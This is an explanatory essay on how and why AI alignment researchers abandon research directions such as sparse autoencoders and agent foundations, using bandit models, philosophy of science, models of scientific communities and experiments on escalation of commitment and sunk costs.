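# How and when alignment researchers abandon research directions, and what delayed exits cost

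## What it means to abandon a research direction

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems follow human intentions and values, including systems that may come to outperform the people who supervise them. The modern field grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago, and until recently most academics dismissed it as fringe. Much of the work still happens outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own alignment teams. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research also do alignment work, as do university groups and independent researchers who live on small grants. Researchers from these groups collaborate freely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*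 (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, Harvard, MIT and several other organizations.

The companies pay for their own teams. Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder outside them, and mostly spends the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The next largest funders are the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates their 2026 funding at $250 million and $200 million respectively.

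Agent foundations, one of two directions that come up often in the history of the field, is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, decisions and agency are. People who pursue it suspect that nobody can reliably align a powerful agent without first defining precisely what an agent is and what it means for one to have a goal. They usually work in very small groups and produce definitions and theorems.

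Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers break a trained network into components, propose what each one computes and test the proposal. They hope to one day detect deception by examining a model's internals. Much of this work has relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to represent a model's internal activations as a few active features that people can interpret. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annual index of active work, counts more than 100 full-time researchers in interpretability and ten or fewer in most of the theory programmes it lists.

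### The forms an exit takes

A research direction, or agenda, is a line of work with a shared goal, a method and a bet about what will help. Directions are hard to count because one agenda can span several teams and one researcher can belong to several agendas. A researcher can therefore leave, a team can disband or a direction can end without the other two happening. An exit is any end to serious investment in a direction, and few exits are clear-cut.

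- A team can deprioritise a direction, which means cutting investment while keeping the direction as a tool or a minor activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with SAEs in 2025, in a post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues.
- A team can pivot, so that the same people move to a different direction. Later that year the same team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that it could check on today's models, as Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).
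- An organisation can spin a project out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, began inside the Alignment Research Center.
- A company can close a team, as OpenAI did with its Superalignment team in 2024.
- The money can go. The Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants to individual researchers, closed in August 2026.
- People can drift away without an announcement. Anthropic's work on "externalised reasoning oversight", which meant supervising a model through the reasoning it writes out, had named researchers and papers in the 2023 edition of the annual index. In the 2024 edition it sits among the agendas with no public output that year.

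A spin-out is an exit only for the parent organisation, since the direction continues and may do better on its own. Drift is the hardest of these to interpret. The index uses only public information, so an agenda with no recent public activity may have been abandoned, kept secret or continued under another name. By 2025, for example, several organisations were actively working on supervising models through their written reasoning, mostly under the name of chain-of-thought monitoring.

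Even when a team closes, it can be unclear whether its research direction has been abandoned. The 2024 index places "the name" of the Superalignment team in its graveyard of inactive work, and a reader objected in the comments that the whole team had gone, along with its leaders. One of the contributors replied that related work continued in another OpenAI group and elsewhere in the field. The reader then agreed that the agenda was still active and that only its flagship team was gone. A name can also stay in use after the work it first described has changed. Shard theory began as an account of how values form in humans and might form in AI systems, but the index now describes its descendants as more of an empirical machine-learning agenda.

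### Why directions end

Researchers may abandon a direction because experiments count against it, or because years of theory have brought the hoped-for result no closer. They may also leave a direction that works as well as it ever did because something better is available. Or somebody outside the research, such as a manager, a university or a funder, may end it for reasons of their own.

People often confuse these reasons, which matters because each has different implications for later researchers. If a direction failed on the evidence, others should be wary of pursuing it. If researchers left for a better option, the old direction deserves another look if that option disappoints. If the decision came from outside, it may not be evidence about the research at all, and it might be right for someone else to pick the work up.

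Many of these outside decisions concern funding. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund attributed its closure partly to institutional friction around grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy. Manifund reports that the fund's recorded grants had already fallen from between 100 and 200 a year to 20 in 2025, so researchers seeking renewal that year faced a much smaller pool of grants, whatever their results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn and others, withdrew a recommended grant to one alignment theorist in October 2026 over his public statements. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund, paid for by AI companies and philanthropies, that needed a new manager because the institute running it was winding down.

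A research direction can end without anyone deciding to abandon it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications affected which projects people were willing to start, since a researcher who expects to be refused permission to publish has little reason to spend months on the work. To outsiders, this would look much like researchers losing faith in the direction.

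Researchers tend to abandon a direction for several reasons at once. When the Google DeepMind team stepped back from SAEs, it cited its own negative results, negative results from other groups and a wish to explore other areas. Even when researchers leave because of evidence, others can disagree about what that evidence counts against. Marks, an interpretability researcher who debated the decision with the team, thought that some of the failures should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole rather than in SAEs specifically. If he is right, a researcher who left SAEs for another kind of interpretability drew too narrow a lesson from those failures.

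### Leaving too late and leaving too early

A delayed exit means staying in a direction after the available evidence favoured the best alternative. This refers to the evidence people had at the time, so if a direction collapses in 2026, it doesn't follow that everyone working on it in 2023 had stayed too long. Because the definition also requires a better alternative, a team whose direction has stalled is not late if it has nothing better to work on. A team can also be very late while still publishing good papers, if the evidence favours another direction.

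A premature exit means leaving a direction that would have produced worthwhile results with further work. It is much harder to establish than a delayed exit, because the further work usually never takes place once people leave. A researcher can leave for sensible reasons and still turn out to have left too early. Any collection of known cases will probably contain too few premature exits, because they leave almost no record unless somebody comes back to the idea, whereas delayed exits leave late papers and spent grants.

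The loss from a delayed exit is the difference between what people produced by staying and what they would have produced elsewhere. If eight researchers stay eighteen months too long, they spend twelve person-years on the direction. The loss is smaller than that, because their late work was presumably worth something and they would have needed some months to learn a new area.

Money is the easiest loss to count, but it is probably the least scarce resource at present. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and names its own staff time as the main limit on what it can do. Lost person-years are therefore more serious than lost money. The 2024 index estimates that between 10 and 50 people worked full-time on SAEs, so each year of delay by the whole group would use up 10 to 50 person-years, which money cannot quickly replace.

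Researchers who delay leaving a direction may also train newcomers in it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and trainees mostly learn whatever their mentors are working on. Gavin, who wrote the editorial for the 2023 edition of the index, guessed with low confidence that mechanistic interpretability already had enough people. He thought more kept joining because it was an easy way into the field and had many ready-made projects. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described the incentives in a 2024 paper: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." A newcomer who trains in a direction that others are starting to abandon may then face skill lock-in, the pull to stay where one's expertise is most useful, and may keep working on it after the mentor has left.

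Finally, if very capable AI arrives on a fixed date, a year spent on the wrong direction leaves one less year for better ones. Coefficient Giving applies the same logic to its grants. It values money that reaches an organisation today more than money that arrives in two years, because hiring and planning take time however large the budget.

Against all this stands what survives an exit, which can be a good deal.

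When a research direction is abandoned, its tools are the most visible thing to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope 2, a large public set of SAEs and related networks, after it had deprioritised research on SAEs. Skills also survive, at least when the new direction is close to the old one. When the same team announced its pivot, it presented the new approach as the natural one for people with a background in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who leave an institution can also continue a direction elsewhere, as some of MIRI's agent foundations group did.

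Negative results are lost unless somebody writes them down. When a failure is well documented, others can avoid repeating it and can use the failed test to measure later attempts. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite one such case, in which other researchers turned an experiment on making models forget information into part of a standard benchmark for SAEs. Smith and colleagues published their own findings as informal notes because they did not think the material suited a paper. Written records of failures are rarer than they should be. Gavin complained in 2023 that the field had no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why", although by his account its active agendas had changed completely in five years. Without that knowledge, a newcomer can spend a year on a direction before learning why the last group gave it up.

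### Why alignment is a hard case

Researchers in every field stay too long in some directions and leave others too soon. In alignment, the usual signals of when to leave are weaker. The 2024 index warned that its own long list was an exercise in quantity and that activity is not progress. A direction can gain publications, trainees and grants without bringing anyone closer to safe systems.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show how hard it is to test whether a research direction should be abandoned. Nobody knows the true concepts inside a language model, so nobody can check an SAE's features against them, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues doubted whether a true set of concepts exists at all. They instead used a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tests whether research is approaching its real goal. SAEs did worse than a much simpler method. Marks replied that even a perfect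 SAE might have done worse, so the result tested a different claim from the one the team cared about. The team considered no single negative result strong enough to justify changing direction and acted on the accumulated results. When every test is open to that sort of objection, a group could go on for years without meeting a result that compels it to stop.

Alignment researchers want methods that will hold for systems more capable than their overseers, but they have to judge those methods on the systems that exist. The Google DeepMind team bet that if a method will be very useful later, it should already make something new possible. Marks similarly expects a rough version of interpretability to be useful now if the field will ever be useful. Another participant in the same discussion was less sure, because simpler methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs may answer most questions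 about today's models and then stop working on later ones. A method that looks redundant now could then become necessary. Researchers who accept the bet can drop a direction after it fails a few fair tests, but those who reject it can defend almost any direction indefinitely. That is a reason to be suspicious of their defense, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

Whether to abandon a direction also depends on how much time is left before transformative AI arrives, which is unknown. A theory programme that needs ten years is reasonable to pursue if the field has fifteen, but nearly useless if it has three. A researcher can therefore have good reason to leave a direction because the deadline seems to have moved closer, even if they have learned nothing new about the direction itself. According to Coefficient Giving, many experts have recently moved their estimates towards earlier dates, and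 its own head of AI grantmaking has done the same while remaining uncertain. In response, the funder has one team planning for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other teams spread their work across longer horizons.

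## When quitting is rational, according to models of search

Economists model the choice between staying and leaving as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and can only find out how well each one pays by playing it. Similarly, research teams mostly learn whether a direction works by working on it, and they can't spend the same month on something else. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) lists academics who pursue a common research agenda among the people its model describes.

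### One team and one milestone

Suppose a team gives its direction a 40% chance of working. If the direction works, the team has a 10% chance each month of reaching a milestone worth 100 units. Otherwise, it never reaches the milestone. The team also has an alternative that reliably yields 2 units a month, which it will switch to as soon as it reaches the milestone. These numbers are invented to show which quantities matter.

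An empty month is weak evidence against the direction, because a direction that works still produces an empty month 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the direction works after n empty months is

0.4 × 0.9ⁿ ÷ (0.4 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.6)

After six empty months, for example, the chance is 0.21 ÷ 0.81, or about 26%, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53. The expected value of one more month is that chance times 10% times 100.

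| Empty months | Chance that the direction works | Expected value of one more month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 26% | 2.6 |
| 9 | 20.5% | 2.05 |
| 10 | 18.9% | 1.9 |
| 12 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 24 | 5% | 0.5 |

A month on the alternative is worth 2, so the team should leave once the chance drops below 20%, which happens after ten months without the milestone. The team only needs to consider the next month. The chance keeps falling as long as the milestone doesn't arrive, and the team leaves if it does, so what the team learns can't justify staying for a month worth less than one on the alternative.

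The ten months of past work affect the decision only through what they taught the team, although people in laboratory experiments often let the effort itself sway them. When the team leaves, it still believes the direction has almost a one in five chance of working. If many teams faced this choice and all followed the rule, nearly a fifth of those that left would be giving up on a direction that would eventually have succeeded.

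If the team stays until month 24 without reaching the milestone, it loses fourteen months of the alternative's output, or 28 units. But at month ten it still has a 14.5% chance of reaching the milestone by month 24, which is worth 14.5 units. Because the team would move on as soon as it reached the milestone, it also recovers about 2 units on average. The expected loss from staying is therefore about 11 units, or five and a half months of the alternative's output.

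A team that leaves five months late loses about 2 units, the value of one month on the alternative, and a team that leaves five months early loses about the same. The two options are almost equally good near the threshold, so the exact month matters little. The larger losses come from staying an extra year or more and from never trying the direction, which loses about 9 units.

All this assumes that the milestone pays once. Cripps and colleagues study a direction that keeps on paying after its first success, and there it makes sense to persist for much longer, because one success reveals a source of many more. They derive the belief at which a lone researcher should stop:

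p* = μs ÷ ((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is what the safe alternative yields per month, g is what a good risky direction yields per month on average, and μ is the monthly discount rate divided by the monthly rate at which successes arrive. With the team's numbers (s = 2, g = 10) and a discount rate of 1% a month, the cut-off is about 2% instead of 20%, and the team should stay for nearly three years. People who defend a stalled direction therefore have a much better case if they can argue that the milestone would start a productive line of work, rather than be a single useful result.

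A deadline with an unknown date has the opposite effect, because it works like a higher discount rate. If the deadline has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the same formula gives a cut-off of about 8%, and the team should leave after roughly twenty months.

### Retraining and a fixed deadline

So far the example has left out any loss from moving. Now suppose the ten empty months have passed, the deadline is eight months away, and retraining for a move would lose the team 20 units. The alternative can yield at most 16 units before the deadline, so moving would lose at least 4 overall. If the team stays, the direction has an 18.9% chance of working and, if it works, a 57% chance of reaching the milestone in time. Staying therefore yields an expected 10.7 units, so the team should stay.

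It should stay even if the direction is certain to fail, because gaining nothing is better than losing 4. In practice, it could spend the time writing up why the direction failed. If its chance is still 18.9%, moving is better than staying only when the deadline is at least nineteen months away.

Neither change would have this effect alone. Without a deadline, the team needs the same retraining whenever it moves, so it gains nothing by waiting. If moving required no retraining, the team could compare a month of work in each direction, however few months remained. With both a deadline and retraining, there is eventually too little time left to make up for the time spent retraining. This complicates the common argument that people should drop slow directions immediately because timelines are short. Short timelines are a reason to leave while there is still time to become useful elsewhere, but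 a reason to stay after that.

Publication records suggest that changing subject does set researchers back, though a fixed penalty of 20 is a simplification. The penalty also differs between researchers. Newcomers have to train whichever direction they pick, so the training cancels out and they should compare 16 units with 10.7. An experienced team can therefore be right to stay in a direction that it should advise newcomers not to join.

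### When nobody can name the milestone

The team could work out when to leave because it knew what a milestone would look like and how soon a good direction should produce one. Suppose instead that a working direction has only a 1% chance each month of producing anything recognisable. After 24 empty months, the team's confidence in the direction should fall only from 40% to 34%, because those months provided almost no evidence. But progress this slow is only worth the wait if the milestone is worth more than 500 units, rather than 100. People who work on such a direction have to defend it by how valuable success would be, since its record provides little evidence either way.

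A team can also go wrong by choosing the milestone after the work is done. If any respectable paper counts, a hopeless direction will produce milestones about as often as a good one, and the team will learn nothing from reaching them. This is the main argument for a kill criterion, a condition and date fixed in advance for stopping a project. The criterion doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to stop bad directions noticeably more often than good ones.

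Deciding when to quit is harder still when researchers don't know how difficult the problem is. Suppose the team still gives its direction a 40% chance of working, but thinks that if it works, the monthly chance of reaching the milestone is equally likely to be 10% or 2%. The team should now quit after only three months without the milestone, even though it would still give the direction a 36% chance of working. The decision depends on how likely the milestone is next month, so a direction can be sound but too slow to be worth pursuing. Someone who argues only that agent foundations is probably on the right track hasn't yet shown that people should work on it.

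*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyses a richer version of this problem. An agent can spend resources to think of new approaches, each of which may be valid or flawed, and doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard. If the agent knew the difficulty, it would never return to an approach it had dropped, but when it doesn't know, the best policy alternates between new approaches and old ones. Each failure of a new approach is some evidence that the problem is hard. If it is hard, the earlier failures are weaker evidence that the old approaches were flawed, so those approaches become worth another try. Wu also finds that the agent should spend longer on its existing approaches before each new one.

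Wu then adds an investor, who pays for the search and gives the searcher a share of any success. The searcher stays with each approach longer than is best for the two of them together. Although the searcher works hard and wants to succeed as soon as possible, they bear the trouble of starting something new and receive only part of the reward. In some cases the investor's best contract tolerates early failure or even rewards it. The parallel with grants is loose, because alignment researchers don't usually own a share of their results, but it suggests that funders can cause delayed exits without anyone acting in bad faith.

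People facing a deadline may also return to old approaches. Wu cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which someone short of time looks for a new approach, fails to find one soon enough and returns to the first. This would look like indecision to an observer, but it is the best policy in the model.

### Lakatos and Feyerabend on giving up

Philosophers of science have argued about similar decisions for whole research programmes, where nobody can estimate the monthly chance of success. Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can specify observations that would prove it wrong. Imre Lakatos thought this was too strict. Scientists often keep theories that observations contradict, and he thought they were often right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives two of his examples. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't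 fit Newton's mechanics, but they kept his theory until Einstein had a better one. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift as the earth moves, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after he published the theory.

Lakatos therefore judged a series of theories instead of a single one. The theories in a research programme share a hard core of claims that researchers refuse to give up. When a prediction fails, they change the assumptions around the core. The programme is progressive if the new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if researchers only explain away failures after the event, or if their new predictions keep failing.

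That test doesn't apply directly to mathematics or philosophy, which mostly don't predict observations. Lakatos developed another version, which fits agent foundations better, in a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. This raised sub-problems, which raised further sub-problems, and because he solved some of them, his programme looked busy and successful to its supporters. It ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift. He objected to people solving only the problems that their own programme had created. He didn't mind researchers ending up with a different problem from the one they started with, as long as the new one was more interesting.

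A theory group could apply this test to its last few results by asking whether each one bears on how to align an AI system or only on a difficulty in the previous result. I expect the answers would be open to dispute, but the group could reach them without waiting for an experiment.

Lakatos set no time limit for abandoning a degenerating programme, and Paul Feyerabend argued that he couldn't. If scientists and funders treat "degenerating" as an instruction to leave, they will end some programmes that would have recovered. Lakatos accepted that such recoveries happen, but one that came after his death is awkward for his method. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active encouragement, judged that the programme attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported large differences in IQ scores between generations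 that heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the leading one.

Lakatos answered the charge by saying that a philosopher's job is to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or funders. In his view, people may stay in a degenerating programme as long as they admit its failures. Feyerabend objected that a criterion that tells nobody what to do forbids nothing, so Lakatos could disapprove of people's choices but not rule them out. Lakatos's surviving letters to Feyerabend contain no counterargument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as open.

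Feyerabend's objection is weaker under a deadline, because a field with five years left can't count on a recovery that takes thirteen, let alone three centuries. But the worked model supports a better reply, which holds without a deadline too. Feyerabend objected to a rule that condemns a programme, and the team that leaves after ten months isn't condemning its direction. Its decision already allows for an 18.9% chance of recovery, and it leaves because an alternative has a higher expected value. Researchers can derive a time limit once they specify the value of success, how fast a good direction should progress and what else they could be doing. A programme's record alone isn't enough, so Feyerabend was right about the criterion that Lakatos actually proposed.

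His worry also holds for a whole field. If one team leaves, another can still bring about the recovery, unless a dominant funder applies the same rule to everyone and nobody is left.

### Why a field may want stubborn members

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the old phlogiston theory of combustion and Lavoisier's new chemistry. An experiment shifts the evidence from 51–49 for the old theory to 51–49 for the new one, and every chemist immediately switches. Each has behaved reasonably, yet the community has put all its effort into a theory that is barely ahead. Kitcher would rather have a few chemists keep working on the old theory. His real example is continental drift, which seemed physically impossible in the 1920s and 1930s. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it anyway, and Kitcher thinks science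 was better off for their persistence even if it was unreasonable of them.

He also works out how many people should stay. Suppose N researchers can use either of two methods, and that the chance of success with a method rises with the number of people n who use it, as p(1 − e^(−kn)). The ceiling p is the chance with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. If both methods have the same k, the best number to assign to the more promising one is

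n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

In a field of 100 people, with ceilings of 50% and 10% and k = 0.05, the best division puts 66 people on the better method and 34 on the other. This gives the field a total chance of success of about 56%, compared with about 50% if everyone worked on the better method, because the last 34 people would add almost nothing there.

By the same formula, persisting with the worse method is harder to justify in a small field. With these numbers, everyone should use the better method if there are 32 people or fewer. A deadline can have the same effect as a small field. If progress depends on total person-years, 100 people with a quarter of the time can do only as much as 25 people with all of it, so they should all use the better method too. Kitcher also considers methods that need a minimum number of people to make progress. If a method needs the whole community to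 reach its full potential, everyone should work on the better one, and a single person who stays with the other achieves very little. Most alignment theory programmes are very small, so their defenders need to believe that a handful of people can make real progress.

According to the lecture *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher argued that scientists who want fame may serve the community better than those who only want the truth, because some of them will volunteer for the less promising method. The philosopher Michael Strevens made a related case for the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit. In a crowded direction each researcher has a small chance of being first, so some will prefer a neglected one. This works less well if jobs and mentors are concentrated in the popular directions, as Gavin thought they were in mechanistic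 interpretability.

Researchers also have a strong incentive to leave the risky work to others. In the model of Cripps and colleagues, everyone can see everyone else's results, so each researcher prefers to do safe work while the others experiment. When all of them behave alike, they stop at the same belief as a lone researcher would, and together they experiment no more than that researcher would have. A field of many teams can therefore leave a direction too early. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) extend the model to two players with different safe options and find an equilibrium in which the player with the better safe option experiments less. Applied to alignment, this suggests that the people with the best alternatives may leave first, and that their departure is weaker evidence against a direction than it seems.

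The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a different cause of early exits, results that spread too quickly. In his models, scientists choose between theories, test the one they prefer and see their neighbours' results. A few unlucky results can turn a well-connected community against a good theory before anyone has tested it properly. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), he argued that less communication helps in some circumstances. Strong prior beliefs have a similar effect, since people who hold them don't give up after a few bad results.

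But Zollman wanted the disagreement to be temporary. In passages quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he warns that limited information and extreme beliefs are "not independent virtues" and that together they make disagreement too stable. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also says the mechanisms that keep a field diverse can do harm when they delay agreement on a successful theory. The general benefit of a period of diversity holds across the models, but the detailed results change with the models' assumptions, and a real community seldom knows which assumptions fit it.

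Alignment has some of each problem. Researchers collaborate across organisations and read the same forums, so a negative result from a prominent team can reach everyone within days. But companies withhold some of their work, many failures go unpublished, and some researchers hold strong views about what alignment requires. This mix of limited sharing and strong views is close to the combination Zollman warned about. With a deadline, a minority of holdouts is useful only if the rest of the field can learn from them in time to act, so they have to publish what they find, including their failures.

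### How a false paradigm can hold on

The scientists in Zollman's model follow the evidence. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) ask what happens when senior scientists also favour candidates who share their views. In their model, one of two paradigms is better, but nobody knows which, and scientists never switch paradigms. Senior scientists train students in their own paradigm, and a randomly chosen senior scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent job.

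Better candidates tend to do better research, but the evidence is noisy. Akerlof and Michaillat define a field's power as the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate from the worse paradigm. If judges are unbiased, the better paradigm always wins eventually, and low power only delays this. When judges are biased, however, the better paradigm is certain to win only if power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε), where α is the probability that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate from the better paradigm and ε is the size of the bias.

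Suppose unbiased judges would reject 40% of better candidates and 50% of worse ones, and the bias is 20%. Then power is 50%, below the threshold of about 57%, and the outcome depends on how many senior scientists hold the better view at the start. If fewer than 22% do, that view dies out. At 10%, for instance, its candidates get jobs 54% of the time and their rivals 58%, because most judges hold the worse view, even though they are no more biased than the other judges.

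Power can be low because no good test exists, as in astronomy before Galileo's telescopes, or because the people who decide on careers ignore the tests. In the 1830s the Paris physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients and found a 76% higher death rate among those bled early in the illness. A leading textbook still recommended local bloodletting in 1942. In 1961 George Crile published figures showing that radical mastectomy saved no more lives than much less invasive surgery. Seven years later, radical mastectomy still made up 86% of breast cancer operations in the United States, partly because young surgeons established themselves by performing it well.

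These causes need different remedies. If interpretability researchers can't agree on what a failed proxy task shows, they need better tests. But another test won't help much if they agree and mentors and funders still choose people for their skill with the old method. Akerlof and Michaillat think the same dynamics could apply to hiring, grants and journals. *Beetles*, an earlier version of their paper, extends the argument to hierarchical organisations, where people with the wrong view can take over the top positions.

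When a field has a deadline, how fast it changes matters more than where it ends up. Suppose each senior researcher trains one new researcher a year. In the example above, the better view's share of the field would fall from 10% to about 8% in five years. If all the bias disappeared and power rose to 60%, its share would still reach only 23%. Even when promotion works properly, it is too slow to correct a field within five years. Established researchers would have to change their minds, which Akerlof and Michaillat assume never happens. In alignment some of them do, as the Google DeepMind team's pivot shows.

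## Experiments on persistence and projects with stopping rules

The team in the worked example stopped after ten months because it considered only what the next month was worth. Psychologists have been testing since the 1970s whether people can decide this way. They call the opposite escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. Most participants were students or online volunteers making imaginary decisions. But the experimenters chose which situation each participant faced, so the causes of persistence are easier to identify than in the history of a real research group.

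### Responsibility for a failing choice

In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Some students chose which division should get $10 million. The others learned that another officer of the company had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which one division had recovered and the other had kept declining. With those results in hand, they divided a further $20 million between the two.

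Staw measured how much money students gave the division that had received the first $10 million. They gave it more if they had chosen it themselves and more after bad results than after good ones. They gave it the most when they had chosen it and it was failing. Staw attributed this to self-justification, arguing that people kept funding the division to avoid admitting a mistake.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with the same materials and 400 Americans recruited online. On average, they gave the following amounts to the division chosen first:

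| Results since the first choice | Participant made the choice | Another officer made the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Bad | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

Participants favoured the division they had chosen themselves nearly as much as Staw's students had. But they gave a division less money after bad results, which is the reverse of what Staw found, and having chosen the division affected funding no more when it was failing than when it was doing well.

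Participants may also have stayed loyal to the division they chose because they thought better of it from the start. A participant who picked the consumer division presumably liked something in its figures, while one who inherited that choice may have preferred the other division all along. The two would then disagree about the next $20 million even if neither cared about looking foolish. Similarly, a research team chose its direction because it thought the direction was promising, so it can be more optimistic than an outside reviewer without deceiving itself.

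Other attempts have found even less. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran a Polish version with 365 people. Participants gave more to the successful division, regardless of who had chosen it. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only people who had chosen the failing division themselves. They found no escalation, although reactions to the bad results varied with personality. For example, people who tend to attribute events to outside forces cut the division's funding, while those who tend to attribute them to their own actions split the money about evenly. The earlier results that Białek and colleagues review are also mixed. One study found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones, and another found none in marketing decisions.

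Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out of the Polish version because writing a justification also helps people remember the information behind it. The omission matters if writing the justification helps create the attachment, because researchers often justify their directions in grant proposals and public posts.

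People might also persist because they dread leaving just before success. In 2007 Wong and Kwong reported that people were more willing to continue a bet if they would learn its outcome even after withdrawing. Researchers who leave a direction can usually learn its outcome too, by watching whether others make it work. Dhanda and colleagues tested the idea on 568 Americans, who imagined a $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. Neither expecting to learn the outcome nor being responsible for the bet detectably affected their willingness to continue.

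These replications give some reason to expect that a team will value its research direction more than a newcomer would after seeing the same results, but little reason to expect that bad results will make the team work harder on it.

### Money and effort already spent

A sunk cost is one that nobody can recover. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) reports ten experiments on whether such costs affect decisions. In the most famous, students imagined running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money to finish. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane, against the same competitor, and only 10 said yes.

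Arkes and Blumer worried that a plane built for $1 million sounded cheap and inferior, so they asked another group about starting one for $10 million. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But neither comparison group could get a $10 million plane for one more million, as the first group could. A nearly finished project needs less money to finish, which is a sound reason to continue even for someone who ignores past spending. That reason may explain part of the gap between 41 of 48 and 10 of 60. It also applies to a research team with one month left on a two-year project, if the finished result would be worth another month of work.

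The bigger problem with Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip experiment is that students' choices barely changed when the sunk cost was removed. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 trip and a $50 trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Even so, 54% chose the $100 trip, apparently to avoid wasting the larger sum. In a later version, the students had won a free trip and could pick either one, and 51% still chose the $100 trip. Arkes and Blumer treated this version as a test of personal involvement, but it also removed the sunk cost. The students may have doubted that a $50 trip would be the better one.

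The theatre experiment is more convincing because it used real money. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at Ohio University's theatre were charged $15, $13 or $8 at random. Over the first five plays, those who paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets each, against 3.3 in both discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups no longer differed significantly. The evidence is thin, with fewer than 20 people in each group after exclusions. But if the effect of a payment fades after about six months, one large early investment can't keep a researcher in a direction for years. Researchers keep investing, however, so the effect could be renewed every month.

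Arkes and Blumer explain the effect with prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses. Once somebody has lost a lot, a further loss hurts less than a first loss of the same size. Suppose a loss of x dollars feels like −2√x, and a man has a ticket to a football game whose enjoyment is worth +4 to him. A blizzard makes the journey as unpleasant as losing $4, which feels like −4. If the ticket was free, going is worth 4 − 4 = 0 and he doesn't mind either way. If he paid $12, staying at home feels like −2√12, or about −6.9. Going brings his total loss to $16 but lets him enjoy the game, which feels like 4 − 2√16 = −4, so he goes. The same blizzard hurts him less because it adds to an existing loss. On this account, people who have accepted the earlier loss and started again from zero would choose correctly.

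Later experiments made people work for what they might lose. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), participants earned a lottery through a real task and could then swap it for a plainly better one. Only 23% kept the worse lottery. Roughly a third of that effect came from people's tendency to overvalue what they own, so perhaps 15% of participants made what looks like a sunk-cost mistake. Białek and colleagues mention a conflicting experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, in which the same participants showed the sunk-cost effect in imaginary stories but the opposite effect when they had to act.

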